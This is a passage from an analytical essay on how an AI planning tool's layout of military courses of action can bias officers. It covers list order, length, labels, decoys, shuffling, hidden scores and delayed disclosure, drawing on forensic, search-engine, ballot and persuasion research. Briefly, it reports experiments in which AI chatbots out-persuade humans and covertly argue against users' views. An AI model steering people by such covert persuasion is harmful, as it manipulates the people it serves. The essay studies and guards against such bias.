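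The wildfire game described earlier also used a strict rule. Because the AI agent played far better than unaided people, much of the gain from its sets probably came from preventing bad moves. No group received a recommendation it could refuse, so the game cannot show that a set works better than advice. Finding the best set size also took a lot of data, with 400 games at each setting. Straitouri and colleagues say this is a toy game and call for studies of real tasks.

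A planning staff could not adopt the strict rule, because NATO and Marine Corps commanders may combine COAs or order new ones, and an officer who knows that a bridge is down must be free to reject every plan on the screen. Results from people who could choose an option outside the set are therefore a better guide to planning, and those results are more modest.

### Officers and machine proposals

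There is much less evidence from military planners. In the Army War College game where players trusted a flawed plan from Donovan, the organizers had at first discouraged the team from using AI because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the flawed recommendation still delayed the changes the plan needed, and that the team nearly lost the game because of it. Briefly holding the tool back evidently did not prevent anchoring.

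In the War College's cyberattack exercise of July 1, by contrast, the students did not simply follow the AI tool on how hard to hit back. Donovan's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy they finally proposed. It may still have influenced them, since they might have proposed something even milder without it, but no group worked without the tool, so the exercise cannot show whether it did. A recommendation that looks extreme may also be easier to resist than one that looks sound but ignores the supply of fuel.

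Neither the two exercises nor the experiments with pilots and photographs compared a group given one battle plan with a group given several. None of them showed officers the same courses of action (COAs) ranked for one group and unranked for another. The claim that a ranked list of COAs biases a staff more than an unranked set therefore rests on analogy.

### From photographs and flight paths to battle plans

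The analogy is weakest where it depends on a right answer. A photograph of a battery has a correct label, so researchers can separate good advice from bad and count the people who followed each. Nobody can do this for COA B, because even if the brigade crosses downstream and wins, COA C might have won with fewer losses, and the enemy would have made different decisions against it. A researcher could show that a recommendation moved more staffs toward B, but could not easily show that choosing B was a mistake.

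Prediction sets face the same obstacle at an earlier stage, because their guarantee depends on past cases with known answers and no archive of battles is labeled with the best COA. Designers could use the plans that win in simulation, but the guarantee would then hold only against the simulated enemy. A real enemy also tries to make the next battle unlike the last one. The method is better suited to military tasks that have known answers, such as identifying vehicles, than to choosing a plan.

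The flight studies are closer to planning. The pilots were experts who had to choose among many possible routes, weighing fuel, time and safety under forecasts that might be wrong. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, they also differed in how much they valued safety over savings. Seventeen of the 30 went north of the storm to save a little time and fuel, ten went south to be safer and three stayed on the original route. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. The program had suggested the northern route. Seven of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion chose it, compared with five of ten in each of the other groups, a difference well within chance. A recommendation may have less influence when experts hold firm preferences, although a study with ten pilots per group could easily miss a moderate effect.

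Staffs also differ from pilots working alone for about twenty minutes. A staff can spend hours on a plan, and its red cell can attack the plan the tool recommends during the war game. That should catch some mistakes. But a recommendation that reaches the whole staff at once can influence every section in the same direction, and a junior officer may hesitate to object to a plan the chief of staff already likes. The photograph experiments cannot show which effect is larger, because each participant worked alone.

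Commanders can also combine COAs. A commander who sees B and C can merge them, whereas a person who sees "tank or truck" has to settle on one label. Experiments that score people only on picking the right item don't measure this benefit, so they may understate how useful a set of options is for planning.

Researchers could plant a flaw in one COA to test this without having to know which COA is best. Some staffs would see only COA B, some would see B ranked above C and A, and some would see all three unranked. For half of the staffs in each group, B would need more fuel than the brigade has. The researchers would then count how many staffs in each group recommended B with and without the flaw. If staffs shown one of these displays rejected B whether or not it had the flaw, the display would have made them more suspicious of B without making them better at spotting the flaw.

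Such a test would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent level of significance, the number of staffs in each group has to be roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that recommend the flawed plan. If the shares were 40 and 10 percent, as they were for the pilots on the San Antonio flight, 29 staffs in each group would be enough. If the ranking raised the share only from 20 to 30 percent, each group would need about 290. No army is likely to assemble that many brigade staffs for an experiment, so researchers would probably have to test individual officers or small teams of students.

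## Whether people infer a ranking from an unranked set

Any test that compares ranked with unranked displays assumes that people do not infer a ranking from an unranked set. Officers who receive COAs A, B and C with no stated preference can still infer one by treating cues such as position, length or wording as signs of merit.

Officers have some practice in reading options this way, because human advisers have long used sets of options to steer the people they advise.

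### Throwaways and middle options

In *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), a retired Army major who has taught planning writes that staffs are used to producing "a directed COA (with two throwaways)". A directed COA is one the commander has told the staff to develop, and a throwaway is one the staff adds only to reach the required number. If the brigade commander had asked for the downstream crossing, the staff might present COA B in full detail beside an assault on the ford without artillery and a landing with too few helicopters. Anyone could then tell, without a ranking, which plan the staff expected the commander to pick.

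The throwaways do not mislead this commander, who wanted B from the start, but they can't be reused once rejected. Brender points out that a real alternative can still become a branch plan, which the force switches to if circumstances change, or a deception plan, which the enemy is likely to believe because it could have worked.

Steering matters more when advisers favor an option that the decision-maker does not yet favor. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) describes advisers who place the option they want between two extremes so that it looks moderate. It quotes Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts, who studied American decisions in the Vietnam War and found policy papers that set a middle course, usually a gradual increase in troops or commitment, between humiliating defeat and total war. Each increase looked reasonable beside those extremes, but together they added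 up to an enormous commitment that leaders may not have noticed they were making.

### Troop numbers for Afghanistan

According to The National Interest, President Obama's advisers used the same arrangement twice in 2009. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, used it after a policy review early in the year. Later, General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, asked for 40,000 more troops and placed that option between one of 10,000 to 11,000, mostly to train Afghan forces, and one of 85,000 for a larger campaign against the insurgents.

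According to the journalist Bob Woodward, the officials who received these options all recognized Riedel's version as a stunt. In a passage from Woodward that the Cato Institute reproduces, Obama, who had expected to discuss three options, told his military advisers on November 11, 2009, "You have given me one option." His top three military advisers had argued steadily for 40,000 troops. Obama eventually sent 30,000 and ordered withdrawals to begin after 18 months. He had correctly inferred his advisers' ranking and did not simply take the middle figure, but recognizing their preference did not give him a better set of options. His own figure was still closer to 40,000 than to either extreme.

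People who suspect a hidden preference can also overcorrect for it. A former White House official told Rosa Brooks, for a 2013 article from CNAS, a Washington think tank, that planners who expect the White House to halve every number will ask for 100,000 troops when they need 50,000. If the White House then halves an honest request for 50,000, the mission gets 25,000. Each side reads a ranking into the other's numbers, and both can be wrong.

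Advisers may also produce a lopsided set of options unintentionally. Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes (2016), in *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, trace much of the friction between civilian leaders and officers to training. Civilian leaders expect to discuss several options quickly, while officers learn to give their "best military advice" after developing a detailed plan, which takes much longer. A staff that has spent its time on one plan will presumably have developed the others less. *Purely Military Advice*, a monograph from an Army program in advanced military studies, uses the 2009 surge as a case and describes commanders who negotiate over policy as well as carry it out. Senior officers do not always skew the set, however. An opinion article from KUNC (2011), a public radio station, on Obama's June 2011 decision on Afghanistan credits the military with offering options that it did not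 want to execute.

Obama could reason about what his generals wanted and why the 85,000-troop option was on the list. A planning tool has no ambitions or rivalries for officers to reason about, so they have to look for patterns in how it presents options, most obviously the order in which it lists them.

### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

The best evidence on the effect of list order comes from fingerprint examination. An automated system can search a database for prints similar to one found at a crime scene and list the candidates, with the most probable match first. An examiner then compares the candidates with the print from the scene and decides whether any of them matches. Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested whether a candidate's place on the list affects that decision in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*.

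Researchers gave 23 working fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists of candidate prints as part of their normal casework, an average of 160 each. The lists had an average of 15 candidates, which made 55,200 comparisons. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom. A candidate's position doesn't affect whether its ridges match those of the print from the scene, so examiners who judged only the prints would have done equally well wherever the match appeared.

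The position of the true match affected fingerprint examiners' decisions, including how often they wrongly ruled it out. When examiners identified the wrong person, the mistaken candidate was more likely to come from the top of the list, and they made such errors even when the true match was further down. They also spent more time on whichever print came first, according to a summary of this research in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025). The examiners were trained and doing their ordinary job, with all the evidence they needed on the screen, so inexperience is a poor explanation.

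The scores attached to the matching prints had no such effect. If officers behave like the examiners, the program's order will still influence them when a designer tries to turn a ranked list of COAs into an unranked set by deleting only the scores. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police force that is considering shuffling the candidates as well as hiding the scores.

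Following the order makes sense up to a point. Most successful searches put the match at the top, so an examiner who looks hardest there is using time well. But suppose the match comes first on 80 percent of the lists that contain one. An examiner who always chose the top candidate would accuse the wrong person on one in five of those lists, when the right print was a few lines lower. The mistake would be to let an accurate expectation about the order replace comparing the prints.

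### Reversed search results

Research on search engines provides similar evidence from people with no special training. For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eyes of college students as they chose links from Google's results. According to a later study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, each student worked on ten search tasks. One group saw the results in Google's order, another saw the first two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order.

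Swapping two results helps separate the effect of merit from the effect of position. Suppose that in the normal order 60 percent of students click the first result and 20 percent the second. If they choose purely on merit, 20 percent will click the top result after the swap and 60 percent the one below. If they choose purely by position, the top result will still get 60 percent. A figure between 20 and 60 percent for the top result indicates that both merit and position affect their choices.

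The students strongly favored higher links, even when the text displayed for those links was less relevant to the task. Those who received the rearranged pages examined them more carefully but were still less successful than students who saw the normal order. A planning staff that senses something wrong with a list might likewise work harder and still choose worse than it would have with a good list.

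Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, varied where the result people needed appeared on the page. When it was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially if they wanted information rather than a particular website. Choosing a course of action is more like looking for information, because the staff knows what the plan must achieve but not which plan will achieve it.

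The top result's influence has limits. People shown results in reverse order sometimes look further down for a better one. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* found that trust in Google's order had weakened since the first experiment but not disappeared.

The examiners and the students also knew that a machine had sorted their lists by likely merit. The experiments therefore show that people keep following a known ranking after someone has secretly spoiled it. If a heading told officers that the COAs ran from upstream to downstream, they might ignore the order, or they might still lean toward the top one out of habit from years of using search engines, but both possibilities are conjecture.

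### From long lists to three courses of action

Someone comparing 15 fingerprints saves a lot of effort by starting at the top and stopping early, but a staff with three courses of action can read them all, so position may matter less. The closest experiment is a simulated face search. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a face from a security camera with three candidates on one web page. The first candidate always had a confidence score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, but the researchers assigned the faces to those positions at random.

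On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the first face 4.21 for likeness, the second 3.58 and the third 3.20. Yet the 110 people who then named one of the three as the culprit split almost evenly, with 34.5 percent choosing the first, 31.8 percent the second and 33.6 percent the third. Position and score together changed how alike the faces looked but did not measurably change the choice. The margin of error on the 34.5 percent is about nine percentage points, so a moderate tendency to choose the first face could have gone undetected.

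The shift in ratings may matter more to a staff than it did to these volunteers. In the river-crossing matrix, A, B and C tie at 8, so one extra point would put one of them ahead. A cue that changed the ratings but not anyone's instinctive preference could therefore still determine what the staff recommends.

The order of the list could also affect a staff that doesn't read it as a ranking, because the staff may run out of time before it finishes testing the last option. If it plays its six war games in the listed order and has time for only four, it will have played both games for A and B but none for C. It will then know less about C and may call it risky for that reason.

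A staff has protections that a person searching alone lacks. It must give the commander a rationale other than list order, and its logistics and intelligence officers check the same plan for different faults. These practices might cancel the effect of list position, although the fingerprint examiners also had a professional procedure to follow and their errors still favored the top of the list.

### Length and the number of claims

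A commander may take detail as a sign of preference, since human staffs tend to write most about the plan they have worked on most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the amount of argument influences people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations in which AI systems and people tried to persuade members of the public. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems changed opinions more than every group of human persuaders, including elite debaters, several of whom were world champions.

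The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had practiced against it disappeared. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far they changed opinions. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants could barely tell when claims were false.

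Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person cares about. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would make the number a presentation cue. Under any of these explanations, a tool that listed twelve facts in favor of COA B and four in favor of COA C could lead the staff to favor B, even if C's four mattered more. This is an extrapolation, because the AI systems in the experiments were instructed to argue persuasively for one position, and nobody chose from a list.

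The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months. That is reassuring about elections, but a staff that must recommend a course of action within hours will act long before the influence fades.

### Confident wording and hidden persuasion

A tool can also state one plan more firmly than another, for example by writing that COA B "will seize" the far bank but that COA C "may allow" the brigade to seize it. Earlier research had linked emphatic language to an AI system's advantage over human persuaders, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no such link. Their AI systems used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the humans did, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI systems' lead. If an editor evens out the verbs in a set of COAs but leaves one plan with three times as many facts, the larger problem may therefore remain. However,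 the researchers did not vary the wording on its own, so confident language could still have some effect.

A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, counts against reading these results as evidence that a planning tool could steer officers for weeks without their noticing. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

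Covert influence was weak in this experiment, but the conditions helped users resist it. They already had a view on the policy, and the subject came up only occasionally among their other questions. Officers who see a COA for the first time may have no prior view, and everything a planning tool displays bears on their choice. The experiment is a good reason to doubt large claims about hidden steering, but it cannot show how much the order or length of three COAs would influence a brigade staff.

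*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when it disclosed its intent to persuade, although 95.7 percent of its claims scored above the study's threshold for accuracy. Officers might similarly discount arguments from a tool that openly recommends one course of action, but give the same arguments full weight when they appear in a set with no stated preference. In that case, an unranked set would reduce the tool's influence but also make officers less skeptical, and the net effect could go either way.

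### Names and labels

The names of the options can also imply a judgment. The letters A, B and C look neutral, but a staff or a tool may use titles instead, and few commanders would prefer a plan called "Long Shot" to one called "Hammer".

The other task in the face-search experiment comes closest to a test of labels. Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned one line of biography to each of three faces: past convictions for similar crimes, imprisonment at the time of the robbery, or service in the Coast Guard. People most often picked the face paired with the past convictions. The effect on ratings of likeness fell just short of statistical significance.

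The experiment shows that people use information beside an option when they judge the option, but not that a bare title would sway them. A man in prison could not have committed the robbery, so people who used that fact to decide who was guilty were reasoning soundly, even though it had nothing to do with the face. An officer who objects to the name "Long Shot" can also ask who chose it and why.

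### An inferior neighbor

Adding an inferior option to a list can make a similar but better option more appealing. Consumer researchers have known about this since the early 1980s and call it the decoy effect. COA D, the crossing farther downstream on a bad road, is worse than COA B on all four criteria. Suppose D would still lose fewer lives than COA A but be slower. A staff can't easily weigh A's speed against B's low losses, but it can see at once that B is better than D, and this may make B look better than A overall.

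The effect breaks a rule that decision theorists call regularity. Adding an option should not make people more likely to choose one that was already there:

P(choose B from A, B and D) ≤ P(choose B from A and B)

If 50 staffs in 100 choose B over A, and 60 choose B once D is added to the list, then adding D has shifted choices toward B even though nobody wants D. The shift could still be reasonable if the staffs learn something from D. For example, D might show that the tool searched the whole downstream stretch and found nothing better than B.

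The decoy effect is more reliable when options are described with a few numbers than when they are shown in pictures, and a decision matrix consists of a few numbers. If the effect carries over to staffs, displaying dominated plans so that officers can spot what the criteria left out has a drawback, because the commander who learns about D and the village may also rate B too highly.

The compromise effect, in which people favor a middle option over extremes, can occur even when no plan is inferior to another. Suppose a tool offers crossings that take two, four and six hours, with 60, 40 and 20 expected casualties. The four-hour plan is in the middle. If the tool replaces the six-hour plan with a one-hour plan with 80 expected casualties, the two-hour plan becomes the middle option. Neither the two-hour nor the four-hour plan has changed, so a commander who preferred four hours to two should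 still do so. A commander who leans toward the middle would switch to the two-hour plan and accept 20 more expected casualties.

McChrystal's figures had the same structure, with 40,000 between a small number and a very large one. A tool could reproduce this structure without anyone intending it. If a staff asks a language model for three distinct plans, the model may return a cautious one, a bold one and one in between, because writing about choices often follows that pattern.

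### What the first position reveals about a language model

A language model chooses each word of a list based on the words before it. The first COA therefore depends only on the request and the background material, while later ones also depend on what the model has already written. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, models gave one solution far more often than an even spread would produce. So the first COA may often be the one the model would have given if the staff had asked for only one.

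That is a reason to expect the order to carry some information, but the answer a model gives most often may not be the one it would rate highest. If the staff asked it to compare its three COAs, it might select the second. The request can also determine the order, as when an officer asks for crossing sites from north to south.

An invented example shows how much a reader could learn from the order. Suppose that each of the three COAs is equally likely beforehand to be the model's favorite, and that the model lists its favorite first 60 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the other possible orders are equally likely. If COA B comes first, the chance that B is the favorite is

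(⅓ × 0.6) / (⅓ × 0.6 + ⅓ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.2) = 0.6

The model lists B first with probability 0.2 whether its favorite is A or C. A reader who knows how the model orders COAs should therefore be 60 percent sure that the first one is its favorite.

The staff cares more about which COA is truly best. Suppose that the favorite is best half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. The chance that the first COA is best is then

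0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4

| Place on the list | Chance that it is the model's favorite | Chance that it is truly best |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% |
| Second | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 20% | 30% |

With no information, each COA would have a one-in-three chance of being best. Inferring a ranking from the order is reasonable because it improves on those odds, but only by about seven percentage points, or one more correct choice in every fifteen. If the tool had openly recommended a COA, the staff could have been 50 percent sure it was best. The unranked set gives the staff two-fifths of the benefit of a recommendation and no reasons they could examine.

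Officers can easily read too much into the order of the COAs. An officer who assumes that the first COA is certainly the model's favorite, and that the favorite is certainly best, treats a 40 percent chance as a certainty. A staff can reasonably use the order to break a tie after doing its own analysis, but the order is a poor substitute for that analysis. If the model's favorite is best only a third of the time, the first COA has no advantage, even if the order matches the model's preference exactly.

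Counting one cue twice is another way to overdo it. Suppose that the model also gives its favorite the longest description 60 percent of the time, and that B is both first and longest. If length and position were independent signs of the preference, the chance that B is the favorite would rise to

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.82

and the chance that it is best to about 45 percent. But the model may simply write most about whatever it writes first. In that case the length adds nothing, and the right answers are still 60 and 40 percent.

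A staff can multiply the error, because its members read the same list. Five officers might each lean toward B only because it came first. A chief of staff who took their opinions as five independent signs of the model's preference would calculate

0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.2⁵ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.99

and feel almost certain, although the five officers have supplied no more information than one. The chief may not even know that the order of the list lies behind their agreement.

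A developer could replace the invented 60 percent with a measured figure. For each of several hundred exercise scenarios, the developer would have the model generate three COAs, then present them in random order in a fresh session and have it choose the best one. With 400 scenarios, the share of choices that were originally listed first would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The test would not measure how often the model's choice is the best COA.

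## Whether the presentation can be made neutral

A developer who finds that a model tends to list the COA it favors first could have the tool shuffle the COAs before displaying them. Readers then couldn't tell from the order which COA the model favors. Over many readers, each COA would appear first equally often, so the display would be neutral on average, but it could still influence each reader toward whichever COA they saw first.

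American election officials have dealt with the same problem for decades. The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025) reports that federal guidelines forbid voting systems from introducing bias for or against any option. It puts the effect of a candidate's position on the ballot at a few percentage points to more than ten.

### Shuffling the order

Before each election, California draws the letters of the alphabet at random and lists candidates in that order. The draw ended the lasting advantage of surnames near the start of the alphabet, but candidates listed first still gained votes. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) covers more than 29,000 local elections held between 1995 and 2021. Non-incumbents listed first gained 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points of the vote, depending on when the election took place.

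First place also helped some candidates more than others, raising a non-white woman's chance of winning by almost nine percentage points and a white man's by just under 2.5. Freeder and colleagues suggest that it helps most when voters would otherwise overlook a candidate. If staffs behave similarly, random placement would matter most for an unfamiliar plan, such as a helicopter landing proposed to a brigade that seldom uses helicopters.

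If the order is drawn at random only once, everyone sees the same option first, and that option keeps its advantage across all readers. The National Bureau of Economic Research sends more than 23,000 subscribers a weekly email listing new papers. The order was effectively random, but Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found in *It's Good to be First* that the first paper was about 30 percent more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited over the next two years. The bureau now puts different papers first for different subscribers, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Research paper by Ina Ganguli and co-authors draws attention*. No paper gains systematically any more, but each subscriber may still favor the one at the top. Some states similarly rotate the names on ballots, moving them one place from district to district.

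Shuffling the list for the commander alone means that chance decides which COA comes first, where the model's preference may have decided it before. The commander makes only one decision, so the luck of the order cannot even out as it could across many voting districts. Shuffling is more useful for a staff. Three COAs have six possible orders, so six officers could each receive a different one, and each COA would come first for two of them. If most of the officers then favored COA B, the chief of staff would know that its place at the top could not explain all of their choices, because only two of them saw it there.

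Shuffling can make searches longer. If a matching fingerprint is first on a list of 15, an examiner who starts at the top finds it in one comparison, but would need eight on average if the list were shuffled. With three COAs, the average rises only from one to two, and a staff should study all three anyway.

Studying all three may even help more than shuffling. *The Power of Rankings* analyzed a field experiment in which the travel site Expedia varied the order of its offers. An offer's position affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they bought it once they had looked. A staff that has to war-game every COA the same number of times might therefore remove much of the effect of position without changing the list. But travelers choosing for themselves are only loosely comparable to a military staff, and position influenced the fingerprint examiners even though their job was to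 compare the candidates.

Shuffling also removes any information about merit that was in the order. In the earlier invented example, the chance that the first COA listed is the best would fall from 40 percent to about 33 percent.

Readers may also misread a shuffled list if they are used to ranked ones. In South Korean local elections, most ballots list the parties by their number of seats in the national legislature, but the ballot for education superintendent rotates the candidates and shows no parties. Lee and Song (2023), in *Misleading Ballot Positions and Invalid Votes*, found that the share of invalid votes for superintendent was 0.18 percentage points lower where a candidate with ties to the first-listed party was also listed first. The difference is small, since about 5 percent of these votes were invalid on average. But an officer who gets a ranked target list and a shuffled list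 of courses of action from the same software could easily mistake one for the other, so a heading should state that the order is random.

The Center for Civic Design prefers lottery balls to computers for the draw, because observers can't see how a program shuffles and the program won't give the same result twice. A planning tool could partly address this concern by saving the order each officer saw.

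### Hiding the scores

Hiding the scores does not remove the influence of position, and it can discard a lot of information. *Next Generation Identification system* (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022) reports tests of the FBI's fingerprint software. The gap between the first and second candidates' scores was the best sign that the first candidate was the right one. When the gap was at least 1,200 points, the first candidate was right in 99.3 percent of trials. An examiner with a shuffled list and no scores could not tell these easy cases from the hard ones.

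Stewart and Kukucka describe hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates as the most cautious approach to face recognition. Their experiment did not test this combination, and *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* calls for more research on how the same change would affect fingerprint examiners' work. The proposal is reasonable, but no results from either field yet show that it improves decisions.

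The size of the gap between scores matters for courses of action (COAs) too. If simulations give COA B a 71 percent chance of success and COA C 70 percent, hiding the figures loses little and may stop officers from treating one point as meaningful. If the figures are 70 and 20 percent, the commander needs to know. A tool could show the scores only when no plausible change in its assumptions would reverse the ranking. Missing scores would still be useful, because officers would know that the COAs were close.

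### Templates and labels

A fixed template gives every COA the same headings, the same number of facts and roughly the same length. For the river crossing, each might get 150 words, with four advantages and four risks. No COA could then look better just because the model wrote more about it. This could matter a good deal, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more. But the template has to put one heading first. If every entry opens with speed, the entry for the ford starts with its best feature and the entry for the downstream crossing starts with its worst.

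Equal length also makes weak plans look better than they are. COA D is worse than COA B on every criterion, so a model would have to use trivial or invented points to fill four lines on D's advantages. B might have seven real advantages, three of which would be cut to fit. It would be safer to describe each COA by answering the same questions about time, losses, surprise and supply, and to let the length vary. "None" would be an acceptable answer under advantages. D's entry would then look thin because the plan has few real advantages.

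Lettered labels cause problems when officers see the plans in different orders. If every officer's list begins with "COA A", two officers will use the same letter for different plans. If each plan keeps its letter, an officer whose list runs C, A, B may guess that A originally came first. Plain names such as "ford", "downstream" and "helicopter" avoid both problems.

Removing one cue can make people rely on others. *Making Sense of Heuristic Choice in Nonpartisan Elections* found that South Korean voters who had no party labels for the superintendent candidates commonly used ballot order, party colors and ideology instead. Officers comparing courses of action with neutral names might likewise pay more attention to position or length, so neutral names will probably work better with a shuffled order and a template than alone.

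### Separate runs and a second model

A language model that writes three COAs in one answer may write the second to contrast with the first, or develop it less thoroughly. If the tool generates each COA in a separate run, none depends on the others, and their order no longer reflects the order in which the model produced them.

The drawback is repetition, since a model may keep returning to one answer, as in Hou and Tang's puzzles. Suppose that a planning model proposes the downstream crossing 65 percent of the time. The chance that at least two of three separate runs propose it is

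3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

The staff would usually get fewer than three distinct plans. It could assign a different site to each run, but then the model could not suggest one the staff had not thought of. Separate runs can also use inconsistent assumptions. If the enemy's reserve arrives in three hours in one run and one hour in another, the COAs will differ for reasons unrelated to their merits. The staff should set common assumptions about the enemy's forces, the weather and the available fuel before any run begins.

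Developers could also have a second model rewrite all the COAs in one style, with equally firm verbs. The benefit may be small, because Hackenburg and colleagues found no link between emphatic language and persuasion. The risk is more serious, because changing "the site may allow a crossing" to "the site will allow a crossing" could remove an accurate warning about the river level.

The second model may also be biased, so it should at least rewrite each COA without access to the others. The tool could prevent the rewrite from changing any number, place or probability, and an officer could compare the two versions to check that no conditions were dropped. That check takes time and exposes the officer to the original wording that the rewrite was meant to conceal.

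### What no layout can remove

Even with all these remedies, each officer still has to read one COA first. If three are shown in columns side by side, one has to be on the left, and in a briefing someone has to speak first. The tool could make officers read the COAs twice, in opposite orders, but they would already have formed a first impression.

The space a tool gives each plan can't be neutral either. Giving every plan equal space makes unequal plans look equal, and giving better plans more space amounts to ranking them. A designer has to accept one of these distortions or some of both.

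Some differences between courses of action should influence the reader. If one crossing would probably cause 60 casualties and another 20, an officer who sees those figures will form a preference, and a display that prevented this would be useless. A realistic aim is for staff to infer a ranking from the losses, timings and risks, and as little as possible from the layout.

### Showing the preference later

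If a tool's analysis favors one course of action, its designers could have it display that result openly, but only after the staff has recorded its own preference. The Dutch police use a similar procedure for fingerprints. An examiner first marks the features visible in the print from the crime scene, and the system locks that analysis before it shows the candidate print. The examiner then marks in blue any further features noticed with the candidate's help, so anyone reviewing the case can tell which ones the examiner found independently.

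Stewart and Kukucka suggest a similar procedure for face recognition as an alternative to hiding the scores permanently. The user records a decision, sees the scores and may then change the decision, as long as the change is documented. They note that this would not necessarily prevent bias but would make its influence easier to see.

A planning staff could study the options unranked and in shuffled order, then record its ranking and reasons. The tool would then show its ranking and reasons, and the staff would log any change it made to its own. If there is no time to do this in sequence, the tool could send its ranking to one officer who takes no part in the comparison and who would share it only after the others had finished.

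The main advantage over permanent concealment is that agreement becomes informative. Suppose that the staff and the tool each pick the best of three COAs half the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that the mistakes fall equally on the other two. They agree on the best COA with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and on a worse one with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

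0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125) ≈ 0.67

When the staff and the tool disagree, each is right 40 percent of the time, and the COA that neither chose is best 20 percent of the time, so disagreement is a good reason to look again at all three. If the staff saw the tool's choice first and adopted it, the two would always agree but be right only half the time. Comparing their choices would also help less if the staff and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, as they might after learning from the same doctrine.

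Permanently hiding the tool's preference is better if that preference is no more accurate than chance, because disclosing it would only add noise. Hiding it may also be better if the preference depends on a value judgment that the commander should make. Otherwise, hiding it discards useful advice and leaves officers to guess at a preference they can't question.

Delayed disclosure has weaknesses too. A staff under pressure may write down a hasty ranking because it knows the tool's answer is coming. Officers may defend a recorded ranking out of pride, or abandon it too quickly when the tool's ranking differs. The procedure also works only if the first display doesn't reveal the tool's preference, so it needs shuffling and a sensible template. For a tool whose preference is reasonably accurate, the two approaches are best used together, with an even layout first and an open statement of the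 preference afterwards.

### A test with sixty planning teams

A headquarters could measure how much a layout influences its own officers. In a hypothetical test, sixty planning teams receive the same river-crossing problem and the same three COAs, which the tool lists in a new random order for each team. Each team recommends one COA, and the headquarters counts how many teams recommend the one at the top of their list.

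If position has no effect, each team has a one-in-three chance of finding its preferred COA at the top. This holds whatever the teams prefer. Even if all sixty favor COA B on its merits, B will come first on only about twenty of their lists. The expected count and its standard deviation are

60 × ⅓ = 20

√(60 × ⅓ × ⅔) ≈ 3.7

Suppose 32 teams recommend the COA at the top. That is 12 more than expected by chance, or about 3.3 standard deviations. Chance would produce a count that high about once in a thousand such tests, so the headquarters could be confident that position had influenced the teams.

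It would know less about how strongly the order influenced the teams. The 32 teams are 53 percent of the 60, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Eighteen teams may have taken whatever came first while the other 42 ignored the order, in which case about 14 of those 42 would have found their favorite at the top by chance. Or the order may have slightly influenced all 60.

The count would not show that the teams chose badly. If the three COAs were about equally good, choosing by position would have done almost no harm. To measure harm, the headquarters could plant a flaw in one COA and count how often teams recommended it from each position. Stewart and Kukucka discuss the similar idea, for face recognition, of adding faces of people known to be innocent.

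The headquarters also could not tell from the count why position mattered. The teams might have assumed that the tool listed its highest-ranked COA first, or they might have spent more time on that COA. The headquarters could repeat the test with sixty new teams and a heading stating that the order is random. If the count fell to about 20, the original teams had probably inferred a ranking. If it stayed near 32, uneven attention would be the more likely cause.

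A low count would not prove that the layout was harmless. The count has to reach 28 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true share choosing the first COA were 40 percent, the count would reach 28 less than one time in five.

Asking the teams to rank all three COAs would give the headquarters more information. Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, shows that if the order is random and nobody follows a pattern on the page, every possible pattern of answers is equally likely, whatever people prefer. In his survey about two elections in Alaska, some people followed patterns even though the candidates were shuffled, most notably by ranking them straight down the page. About a third gave the same pattern on two questions, although very few of them had seen the candidates in the same order both times.

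Three COAs allow six patterns, so sixty teams should produce about ten of each. The headquarters can add up the departures from ten:

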